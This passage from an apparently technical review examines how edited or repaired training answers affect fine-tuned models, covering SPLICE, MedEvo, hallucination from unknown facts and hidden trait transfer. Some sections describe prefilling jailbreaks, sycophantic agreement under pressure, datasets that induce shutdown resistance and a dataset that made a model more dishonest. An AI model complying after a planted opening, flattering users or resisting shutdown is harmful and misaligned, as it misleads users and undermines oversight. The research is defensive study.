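| SPLICE without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 | 820 |
| SPLICE also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 | 927 |

Training on SPLICE traces without damaged ones raised AIME accuracy by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the mean proof score by 0.17 points (0.09 to 0.27) compared with training on ordinary traces. The intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Even the best student averaged little more than 1 point out of 7 on the proofs.

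Training only on the unaided successes did not improve AIME accuracy, so removing the failures was not enough. However, this control set has a third as many examples as the SPLICE sets. Mahdavi and colleagues say they could not enlarge it because it already contains every problem the larger model solved unaided. But they also say that a failure means one stalled attempt, not that the model could never solve the problem. Several attempts per problem would probably have added more successes and made the comparison fairer.

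Removing 121 damaged traces raised AIME accuracy by almost 3 points and the number of high-scoring proofs from 25 to 41. In most of these traces, the tutor had introduced faults while shortening long reasoning. In others, the final solution contained reasoning that didn't belong there. Removing another 219 traces, in which even the strongest hint hadn't led to progress, hardly changed the scores but increased the number of attempts that ended normally. Mahdavi and colleagues had predicted both patterns from the records of how SPLICE built the traces, which makes them more convincing. Still, a gain of almost 3 points from removing 6% of the data is surprisingly large, and repeated training runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

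Training on SPLICE traces without damaged ones had a serious side effect, shown in the last column of the table. The student finished only 820 of its 1,440 proof attempts normally, compared with 1,268 after training on ordinary traces, and it often got stuck repeating itself. When this happened, the researchers cut off the repetition, told the student to write its solution and graded the result.

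The proof scores depend heavily on this rescue. If unfinished attempts counted as zero, the mean would be about 0.87 for ordinary traces, 0.64 for SPLICE without damaged traces and 0.75 for SPLICE without excessive hints. Of the 41 high-scoring proofs in the fourth row, only 17 came from attempts that ended normally, compared with all 20 in the first row. A developer can build the same rescue into a product, and many of the rescued attempts were good. But the student had become worse at ending its attempts. The hints can't be the only cause, because the student trained on unaided successes finished almost as rarely.

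The student also learned to write hints to itself. These hints appeared in about 30% of its proof attempts after SPLICE training, and never after training without hints. Its predictions became more varied just after them, as if it were considering other approaches. It isn't clear that the hints helped. Attempts with them scored about half a point higher overall, but only 0.16 points higher than other attempts at the same problem. The overall difference comes mostly from the student writing hints on problems it could partly solve.

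### Repairs that are worth learning from

In SPLICE, the student imitates another model's continuation. MedEvo tests a version in which the student writes the continuation itself and then learns from the whole repaired answer. Without seeing the correct answer, the auditor, GPT-5.6-sol, identifies the type of error, such as a misread image or a gap in medical knowledge, and gives a short hint suited to that type. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, continues from there.

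Wang and colleagues compared four ways to repair failed answers in the first round of training. Before that round, the student averaged 65.6% on seven medical benchmarks.

| Repair | Successful repairs (%) | Accuracy after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for the type of error, then continue | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| General hint, then continue | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| Hint, then rewrite everything | 57.8 | 63.2 |
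| Rewrite everything without a hint | 36.7 | 61.2 |

Only one of the four improved the student, although all four required the training answers to be correct. Keeping the valid steps and giving a specific hint both seem to matter.

With MedEvo, the student's accuracy reached 69.1% after two more rounds focused on topics where it was still weak. SFT on complete solutions from a stronger model gave 66.9%. The two runs differ both in who wrote the answers and in how questions were selected, since only MedEvo chose new questions based on the student's mistakes.

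MedEvo also limits how unfamiliar a repair can be. The new continuation's average log-probability must be 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token lower than that of the failed one it replaces, measured without the hint. The lower limit removes repairs that are already about as likely as the failed continuation, or more likely, and the upper limit removes those far from the student's usual writing. This resembles the finding that the best reasoning traces to imitate are moderately unfamiliar. MedEvo did not test the limits separately, so their contribution is unknown.

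A higher repair success rate does not necessarily mean better training data. Repairing the 8,000 longest failures succeeded less often than repairing 8,000 random ones (55.7% against 67.5%) but led to higher accuracy after training (66.8% against 64.4%). Too many hints can also lower accuracy. On the long failures, accuracy was close to 67% with one, three or five hints per answer, but fell to 64.1% with eight, below that of the untrained model. In SPLICE, excessive hints similarly helped to complete traces without making them better training examples.

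### Why the continuation hurt in one experiment

The methods place the training loss on different parts of the repaired attempt.

| Method | Steps before the error | Correction or hint | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InT | yes | yes | no |
| CausalOPD | no | yes | yes |
| MedEvo | yes | yes | yes |
| SPLICE | yes | yes | yes |

Only Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the continuation. Mahdavi and colleagues compared complete edited traces with complete ordinary ones, so their gain shows that editing can improve a full trace but doesn't show whether keeping the continuation is better than leaving it out. The results therefore don't contradict each other, and the best choice could differ for three likely reasons.

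The first is what the student has to learn. InT's student already solves problems in its own way and only needs to avoid a particular mistake. SPLICE's student is an instruction-following model that has to learn long reasoning from a larger model, and much of that skill is in the continuation. Without the continuation, most examples would stop before the proof was written.

Whether the targets need a continuation also depends on later training. InT follows SFT with reinforcement learning, in which the student model practises finishing solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. SPLICE and MedEvo stop after SFT, so their targets have to show how to finish an answer. This explains why InT can leave out the continuation. It doesn't explain why including the continuation did harm, because Yang and colleagues measured that harm before reinforcement learning began.

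The harm most plausibly came from the quality of the continuations. On InT's hardest problems, fewer than 2 in 100 continuations succeeded, and the filter checked only the final answer. The tutor in SPLICE checked the written solution against a reference five times. In MedEvo, the student repaired about 72% of failures within five tries, and further checks removed answers with unsupported additions. Reviewers still judged only 78.5% of a sample of MedEvo's repairs to be properly based on the image, so its correct final answers can also come with bad reasoning.

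In CausalOPD, Zhang and colleagues train the student first on complete expert solutions, then on the repaired steps and continuations, and finally with reinforcement learning that starts from the same cutting points. The second stage leaves the early steps out of the loss because the student is practising how to resume from a given text and doesn't have to learn how to produce that text. The evaluator checks every step of the continuation, which should remove most continuations that succeed by luck. The whole method raised the share of fully correct reasoning paths by 23.4 percentage points over a simpler form of training on the student's own attempts, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of loss.

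For agents, *HINT-SD* (2026) found that training only on the turns that caused a failure worked better than training on the whole sequence of actions. This agrees with InT's result that a correction can lose its effect among too much other text. A direct test would train one student on the same repaired attempts with and without their continuations, after checking that the reasoning in each continuation is sound. The likely cause of the harm would be lucky successes if it disappeared, and the extra text itself if it remained.

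## Unintended lessons in edited answers

An edit can be correct and still teach the model something the editor did not intend. SFT raises the probability of everything in the target, including facts that only the editor knows, mistakes that the answer later corrects, and small habits of wording. If the target has no reasoning trace, the model also learns to answer without one. Many of these lessons don't lower the score on the task the developer was working on, so ordinary testing can miss them.

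### A fact the model does not have

If an editor adds the 29.5-day figure to the Moon answer and the model hasn't already learned it, the model will probably learn the habit of giving exact figures faster than the fact itself. Many edited answers put different numbers after phrases like "The cycle takes", and each one strengthens the habit, but a particular number may appear only once. If someone later asks about a minor moon of Saturn, the model may therefore give a precise but made-up period.

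Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted training facts by whether the model already knew them and found that learning the unknown ones made it hallucinate more. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result with newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it never answered correctly, then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before training. Accuracy reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

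In this experiment, Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model used to get the question right. They tested whether this kind of forgetting comes from the model's general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, from a lack of storage space, or from interference between similar facts. They taught the model invented facts about places with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about "Loc_fcfb42" did not cause such mistakes, and even a million coded facts caused almost no forgetting.

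That is good evidence that interference caused the forgetting. It doesn't rule out a habit of making up answers, because the test covered only facts the model had once learned. A model could retain all those facts and still make up answers about subjects it never learned.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to protect the old facts. If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, a developer can train only its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. In their experiment, a model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. If the model does need to learn the new facts, the developer can penalize it for moving away from the predictions of a copy saved early in training. This reduced the drop in accuracy on the old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new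 facts as it did without the penalty.

The damage was smaller on ordinary instruction data. Training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, leaving it 7.4 points below the highest value in any run. With the penalty, training raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Edited answers contain far fewer unknown facts than a dataset designed to have half its facts unknown, so the Alpaca result is probably the better guide to their effect.

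### Imitating someone who sees more

A model can eventually memorise facts about the Moon because they are the same in every conversation. But a laboratory result differs from patient to patient, so if the doctor sees the result and the model doesn't, more training can't teach the model what it is.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this situation in *Shaking the Foundations*. Suppose 30% of patients have high potassium. The doctor writes "Potassium is high. Stop the tablets" in those patients' notes, and "Potassium is normal. Continue the tablets" in the other patients' notes. A model that imitates these notes perfectly, without access to the test results, writes "high" at random 30% of the time, so its statement about potassium is false for 42% of patients ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$).

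The next sentence makes matters worse. In training, "Potassium is high" always came from someone who had seen the result, so those words were reliable evidence about the patient. The model treats the words the same way when it has written them itself. With $z$ for the hidden result, $a$ for the first sentence and $b$ for the second, it continues with probability

$$P(b \mid x,a)=\sum_z P(b \mid x,a,z)\,P(z \mid x,a)$$

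The doctor's choice of $a$ reveals $z$, so once the doctor's note contains "high", $P(z \mid x,a)$ is 1 for a high result. A guess by the model gives no information about the patient, so the correct term in that case is $P(z \mid x)$, which is still 30%. Using $P(z \mid x,a)$ instead is the error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In this example, the model guesses a result and then confidently recommends stopping the tablets.

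They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which change the text but give no evidence about hidden facts. To teach this, they have the expert respond to what the learner did, much as in DAgger. For example, a doctor who reads a result the model invented would write that no real result supports it. For logged edits, it is simpler to put the result in the model's input or remove the editor's addition from the target, as Jeong and colleagues did with their filter. An editor could also write "potassium result pending", which the model can learn to say truthfully.

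### Removing claims the model cannot recall

For facts that should be in the model's memory, a developer can check each one before training. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this with a method called Recall Rewrite:

1. A helper model splits each training answer into separate claims.
2. It writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
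4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
5. The helper model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For the 29.5-day claim, the questions might ask for the time between two full Moons or the length of a lunar month. Asking in several ways helps in case the wording of one question gives the answer away.

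They applied it to 3,468 answers written by volunteers and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. Of the claims that depended on knowledge, 79% were within the base model's knowledge. They also tested UNIT-cut, an earlier method that keeps a claim if the model assigns it a high enough probability in context, and FLAME, which replaces the answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column below is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

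| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones, mostly because the model refused to write half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals were for people the ordinary model had hallucinated about. Some of the caution may come from refusals that the rewriting added to the training data, rather than from the claims missing from that data.

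UNIT-cut gives the cleaner evidence. Its model made about a third fewer unsupported claims than the ordinary model, while making just as many supported ones and refusing no more often. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training targets can therefore reduce invention without making a model state fewer true claims.

FLAME replaced the original answers with ones the model had written itself, and training on these gave slightly worse results than training on the originals. The base model already invents facts, and training it on those inventions leads it to repeat them.

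Two papers suggest less drastic changes. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that replace the single correct token with a softer target, which reduces overconfidence. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a small number of known facts late in training and leaves the rest of the data unfiltered. For edited answers, a developer could run the recall check only on claims the editor added, since the model already produced the others.

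### Answers without reasoning

Reference answers often contain only the conclusion, so training a reasoning model to imitate them can teach it to stop reasoning. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) found this effect while trying to make two models more honest.

One study collected questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly when a system prompt told it to please the user. One question asks which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, and the user suggests Sydney. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers Darwin when asked plainly but agrees with Sydney under pressure. Each training example pairs the pressured prompt with an honest answer as the target.

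After training on bare reference answers, the models almost stopped agreeing with false claims. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94% to 37% for QwQ-32B and to 76% for the DeepSeek model. QwQ wrote fewer than 100 characters of reasoning on 299 of the 300 problems. None of the training questions were school mathematics, but a model either starts reasoning or skips it at the same point in every answer. Training on a few hundred trivia questions was apparently enough to change whether the models reasoned on other kinds of questions too.

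Tang and Khanna also trained QwQ on its own honest answers with the reasoning removed. GSM8K accuracy fell to 79%, a loss of 15 points, compared with 57 after training on the reference answers. Removing the reasoning therefore lowers accuracy by itself, but it can't explain the whole effect of the reference answers, which were also unfamiliar to the model and may have been much shorter. Removing the reasoning also made the honesty training less effective. Software flagged false agreement on 8% of test questions, compared with 1% when the training answers included the reasoning.

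### Targets written without the context

The obvious fix is to keep the model's own reasoning. Tang and Khanna had the model answer without pressure, then trained it to produce that honest reasoning trace and answer under pressure. GSM8K accuracy did not fall, and false agreement nearly disappeared.

These traces had a different fault from the doctor's additions, which depend on something the model can't see. The model had written the traces without the system prompt but could see the prompt when it trained on them, so it learned to reason as if the prompt weren't there. It stopped keeping secrets and often ignored harmless instructions. Its compliance with a rule against commas fell from 100% to 20%.

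To prevent this, they edited the trace to begin with a short passage stating that the system prompt calls for agreement, that the user suggests a particular answer, and that the model will work out the question honestly. They left the rest of the trace and the answer unchanged. They also mixed in harmless tasks with system prompts, using the original model's responses as targets. The results below are for QwQ.

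| Training | False agreement flagged (%) | Secrets kept, of 30 | System instructions followed (%) | Traces mentioning the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 27 | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| Original honest trace | 1.0 | 2 | 74.8 | 34 |
| Edited trace | 1.7 | 9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| Original trace and harmless tasks | 3.5 | 26 | 94.4 | 40 |
| Edited trace and harmless tasks | 2.8 | 28 | 93.6 | 99.4 |

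The edit restored references to the user, but most of the recovery for secrets and instructions came from the harmless tasks. The last column is also biased toward the edited trace, because it counts traces that contain the word "user", which appears in the passage the model learned to insert. A high score may mean only that the model repeats this passage, though the better scores for secrets and instructions suggest that the edit had some wider effect.

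Adding harmless tasks preserves habits that a developer thinks of in advance. The set included 20 secret-keeping scenarios, all different from the test ones, so the model directly practiced the skill it was losing. But a developer can't include examples of every habit worth keeping. Showing the editor the whole prompt, including the system instructions, takes less work and prevents some of the problem.

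### A mistake followed by its repair

Some targets keep the error and add a correction: "It shows phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it. No, that would be an eclipse. We see a changing share of its sunlit half." The aim is to teach the model to catch its own mistakes. With $e$ for the mistake and $c$ for the correction, the SFT loss on these two parts is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,e)$$

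The first term of the loss trains the model to make the mistake, and the second trains it to repair it. If a model makes the mistake with probability $q$ and repairs it with probability $\rho$, the mistake remains in the answer with probability $q(1-\rho)$. Suppose $q$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.3 before training, so 14% of answers end up wrong. If training raises $q$ to 0.6 and $\rho$ to 0.9, 6% end up wrong. If $\rho$ reaches only 0.7, 18% do, which is worse than before training. Leaving the mistake out of the loss could keep $q$ at 0.2, and with $\rho$ at 0.9, 2% of answers would end up wrong.

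Training a model to imitate a mistake can reinforce it even if the model wrote the mistake itself. Imitating a model's own samples has no effect on average at the start of training, but only if the samples are representative. If a developer collects drafts because they contain mistakes, the drafts aren't representative, and imitating them makes those mistakes more likely.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to answer a question and then improve its answer in a second attempt. SFT on corrections collected in advance was often not enough, because the trained model made different mistakes from those in the training data. Models also tended to learn to change little or nothing in the second attempt, which resembles the copying that Wang and colleagues saw in their editing model. The paper's method,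 SCoRe, instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and later gives extra reward for improvement between the two.

The more recent *Search, Fail, Recover* keeps failed steps but doesn't train the model to write them. Software explores possible solutions and checks each step. When a line of reasoning fails, the failed steps stay in the context, and the model is trained to write an instruction to return to a particular earlier step. This corresponds to dropping the first term of the loss above.

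The method worked best on a maze-like task that shows the model only the next available moves. The task requires backtracking because the model can't identify dead ends in advance. Qwen3-0.6B solved 3.8% of these puzzles after SFT on correct paths alone and 76.5% after the full training. A larger model improved from 65% to 82% on small Sudoku puzzles and from 29% to 50% on a block-stacking task.

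Learning to recover explains only part of this improvement, because the full training also adds many new examples of correct steps. On the block-stacking task, backtracking helped with just over 11% of the problems that only the full method solved. On Sudoku, increasing the number of passes over the failed paths from one to three usually lowered the solve rate of the models trained in repeated rounds, even though they chose better points to return to. Like excessive hints, the extra failures made a behaviour more common without improving the solutions.

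### Harmful openings that developers keep on purpose

In safety training, a developer may deliberately leave a bad beginning in an answer. For many models, the first few words of an answer determine whether they refuse. If an attacker can write those words, for example "Sure, here are the steps", the model may continue the answer instead of refusing.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They joined the first part of a harmful answer to a refusal and trained the model to produce the refusal. With $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r$ for the refusal, the loss is

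$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

The harmful opening appears only as context, so this loss never directly rewards the model for writing it. Varying $k$ teaches the model to stop at different points, and including cases with no harmful opening maintains its ability to refuse immediately. Models trained this way were much harder to attack by supplying the start of an answer.

In these targets, a helpful-sounding opening turns into a refusal halfway through, which is incoherent by ordinary standards. This suits the purpose because the model has to abandon an opening that someone else chose. If a developer accidentally included the opening in the loss, the same examples would teach the model to start complying. It is sensible to check the overall refusal rate in any case, since DPO has lowered it even when the preferred answer in most pairs was a refusal.

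### Traits in the rewriter's wording

An edit that adds no facts and removes no reasoning can still pass something on to a model trained on it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software. Other models removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a program removed any that mentioned the animal. The researchers then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it for its favourite animal.

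The trained model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a control copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral GPT-4.1 nano. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 for wolves, elephants and owls, with no clear effect for owls. Even after training on a dolphin-loving model's faithful paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins, the trained model chose dolphins 18 points more often than the control.

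The rewriter presumably chooses many slightly unusual synonyms and sentence patterns, too subtly for a reader to notice. A student model with the same underlying network can reproduce these choices most easily by moving towards the state that caused them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this idea. In its experiment, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model biased towards tigers wrote paraphrases, and training on them gave the student the same preference. A single direction in the student's internal activity carried the effect.

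In the experiment, neutral paraphrases did not significantly change how often the model chose dolphins or eagles, even when the sentences were about those animals. This is the result most relevant to ordinary editing, because a model that edits its own drafts without special instructions has no new preference to pass on. The risk is greater when the editor is the same model with a persona, a strongly worded system prompt or extra fine-tuning. Some developers have a model rewrite its own training data because it assigns the results a higher probability, but the evidence of hidden transfer is also clearest when the editor and the model being trained share the same underlying model. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

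Edited answers may carry less of the editor's style than paraphrases do, because most of their words come from the draft. Training only on necessary changes might reduce the transfer further, but Gisler and colleagues did not test partial edits.

### Datasets selected for their side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary-looking data can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot by reading the data. The paper presents 6,575 small datasets that make models trained on them more likely to show behaviours such as resisting shutdown or reacting emotionally to criticism. One dataset consists of everyday questions and helpful answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and, in 63% of cases, correctly identified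 a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers searched for these datasets on purpose, and rewriting was only one of their methods. In their most productive method, language models invented datasets and kept improving the descriptions that worked. For this search, the researchers trained models on about 190,000 datasets. The size of the final collection therefore shows that many such datasets exist, but not that a developer is likely to create one by accident.

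The method closest to editing trains a small model to rewrite answers from a question-and-answer collection, rewarding it for how much each rewrite pushes another model towards a chosen behaviour. In an early test, where that behaviour was a preference for academic careers, data from the trained rewriter produced an average score of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for data from the same rewriter before this training. The strong effect came from optimising the rewriter, not from rewriting itself. A developer who trains an editor with a reward should be more careful, since the reward could favour a hidden pattern that nobody intended.

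Some of the effects are also weak or unstable. Ordinary training data was enough to pass the original threshold for some behaviours, so Ye and colleagues set a stricter one for a later release. When they retrained models on 540 datasets that had passed it, only 66% passed again. Most of the failures had low scores to begin with.

Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a business-skills dataset unintentionally made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after release. The dataset was not a set of edited answers, but its effect was just as hard to foresee from reading it.

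### Tests that would reveal each problem

A developer can look for most of these lessons by training a second model on a slightly different version of the same data.

| Possible lesson | What to measure | Version to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming unknown facts | Supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals, each counted separately | The same answers without claims the original model can't recall |
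| Inventing missing input | Statements that the prompt and records don't support | The same edits with the missing information added to the prompt |
| Skipping reasoning | Trace length and accuracy on unrelated problems | The same answers with the model's own traces |
| Ignoring context | Obedience to harmless system instructions, including secrets | Targets whose writer saw the whole prompt |
| Repeating mistakes | How often the mistake appears, and how often the model repairs it | The same targets with the mistake left out of the loss |
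| Copying hidden traits | Answers to questions far from the training subject | The same drafts edited by a neutral copy of the editor |

Counting refusals, mistakes and repairs separately matters because a combined score can hide an unintended lesson. Becker and colleagues' main factuality score counts a refusal as fully correct, so a model that refused every question would get full marks. Final accuracy can also improve while a model makes more mistakes and repairs most of them.

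Small differences in scores need repeated runs because scores vary even when the model stays the same. Tang and Khanna tested the same untrained QwQ model twice on 300 GSM8K problems, changing only how they divided the computation between processors, and the scores differed by 5.4 points. Noise of that size could hide a loss of three or four points, though not a fall from 94% to 37%. For hidden traits, the later release by Ye and colleagues offers a useful standard. They trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and counted a side effect only if it exceeded those models' average by more than three standard deviations. Few developers will train 40 extra models for every set of edits, but even a handful would show how much a behaviour shifts when the data contains nothing unusual.
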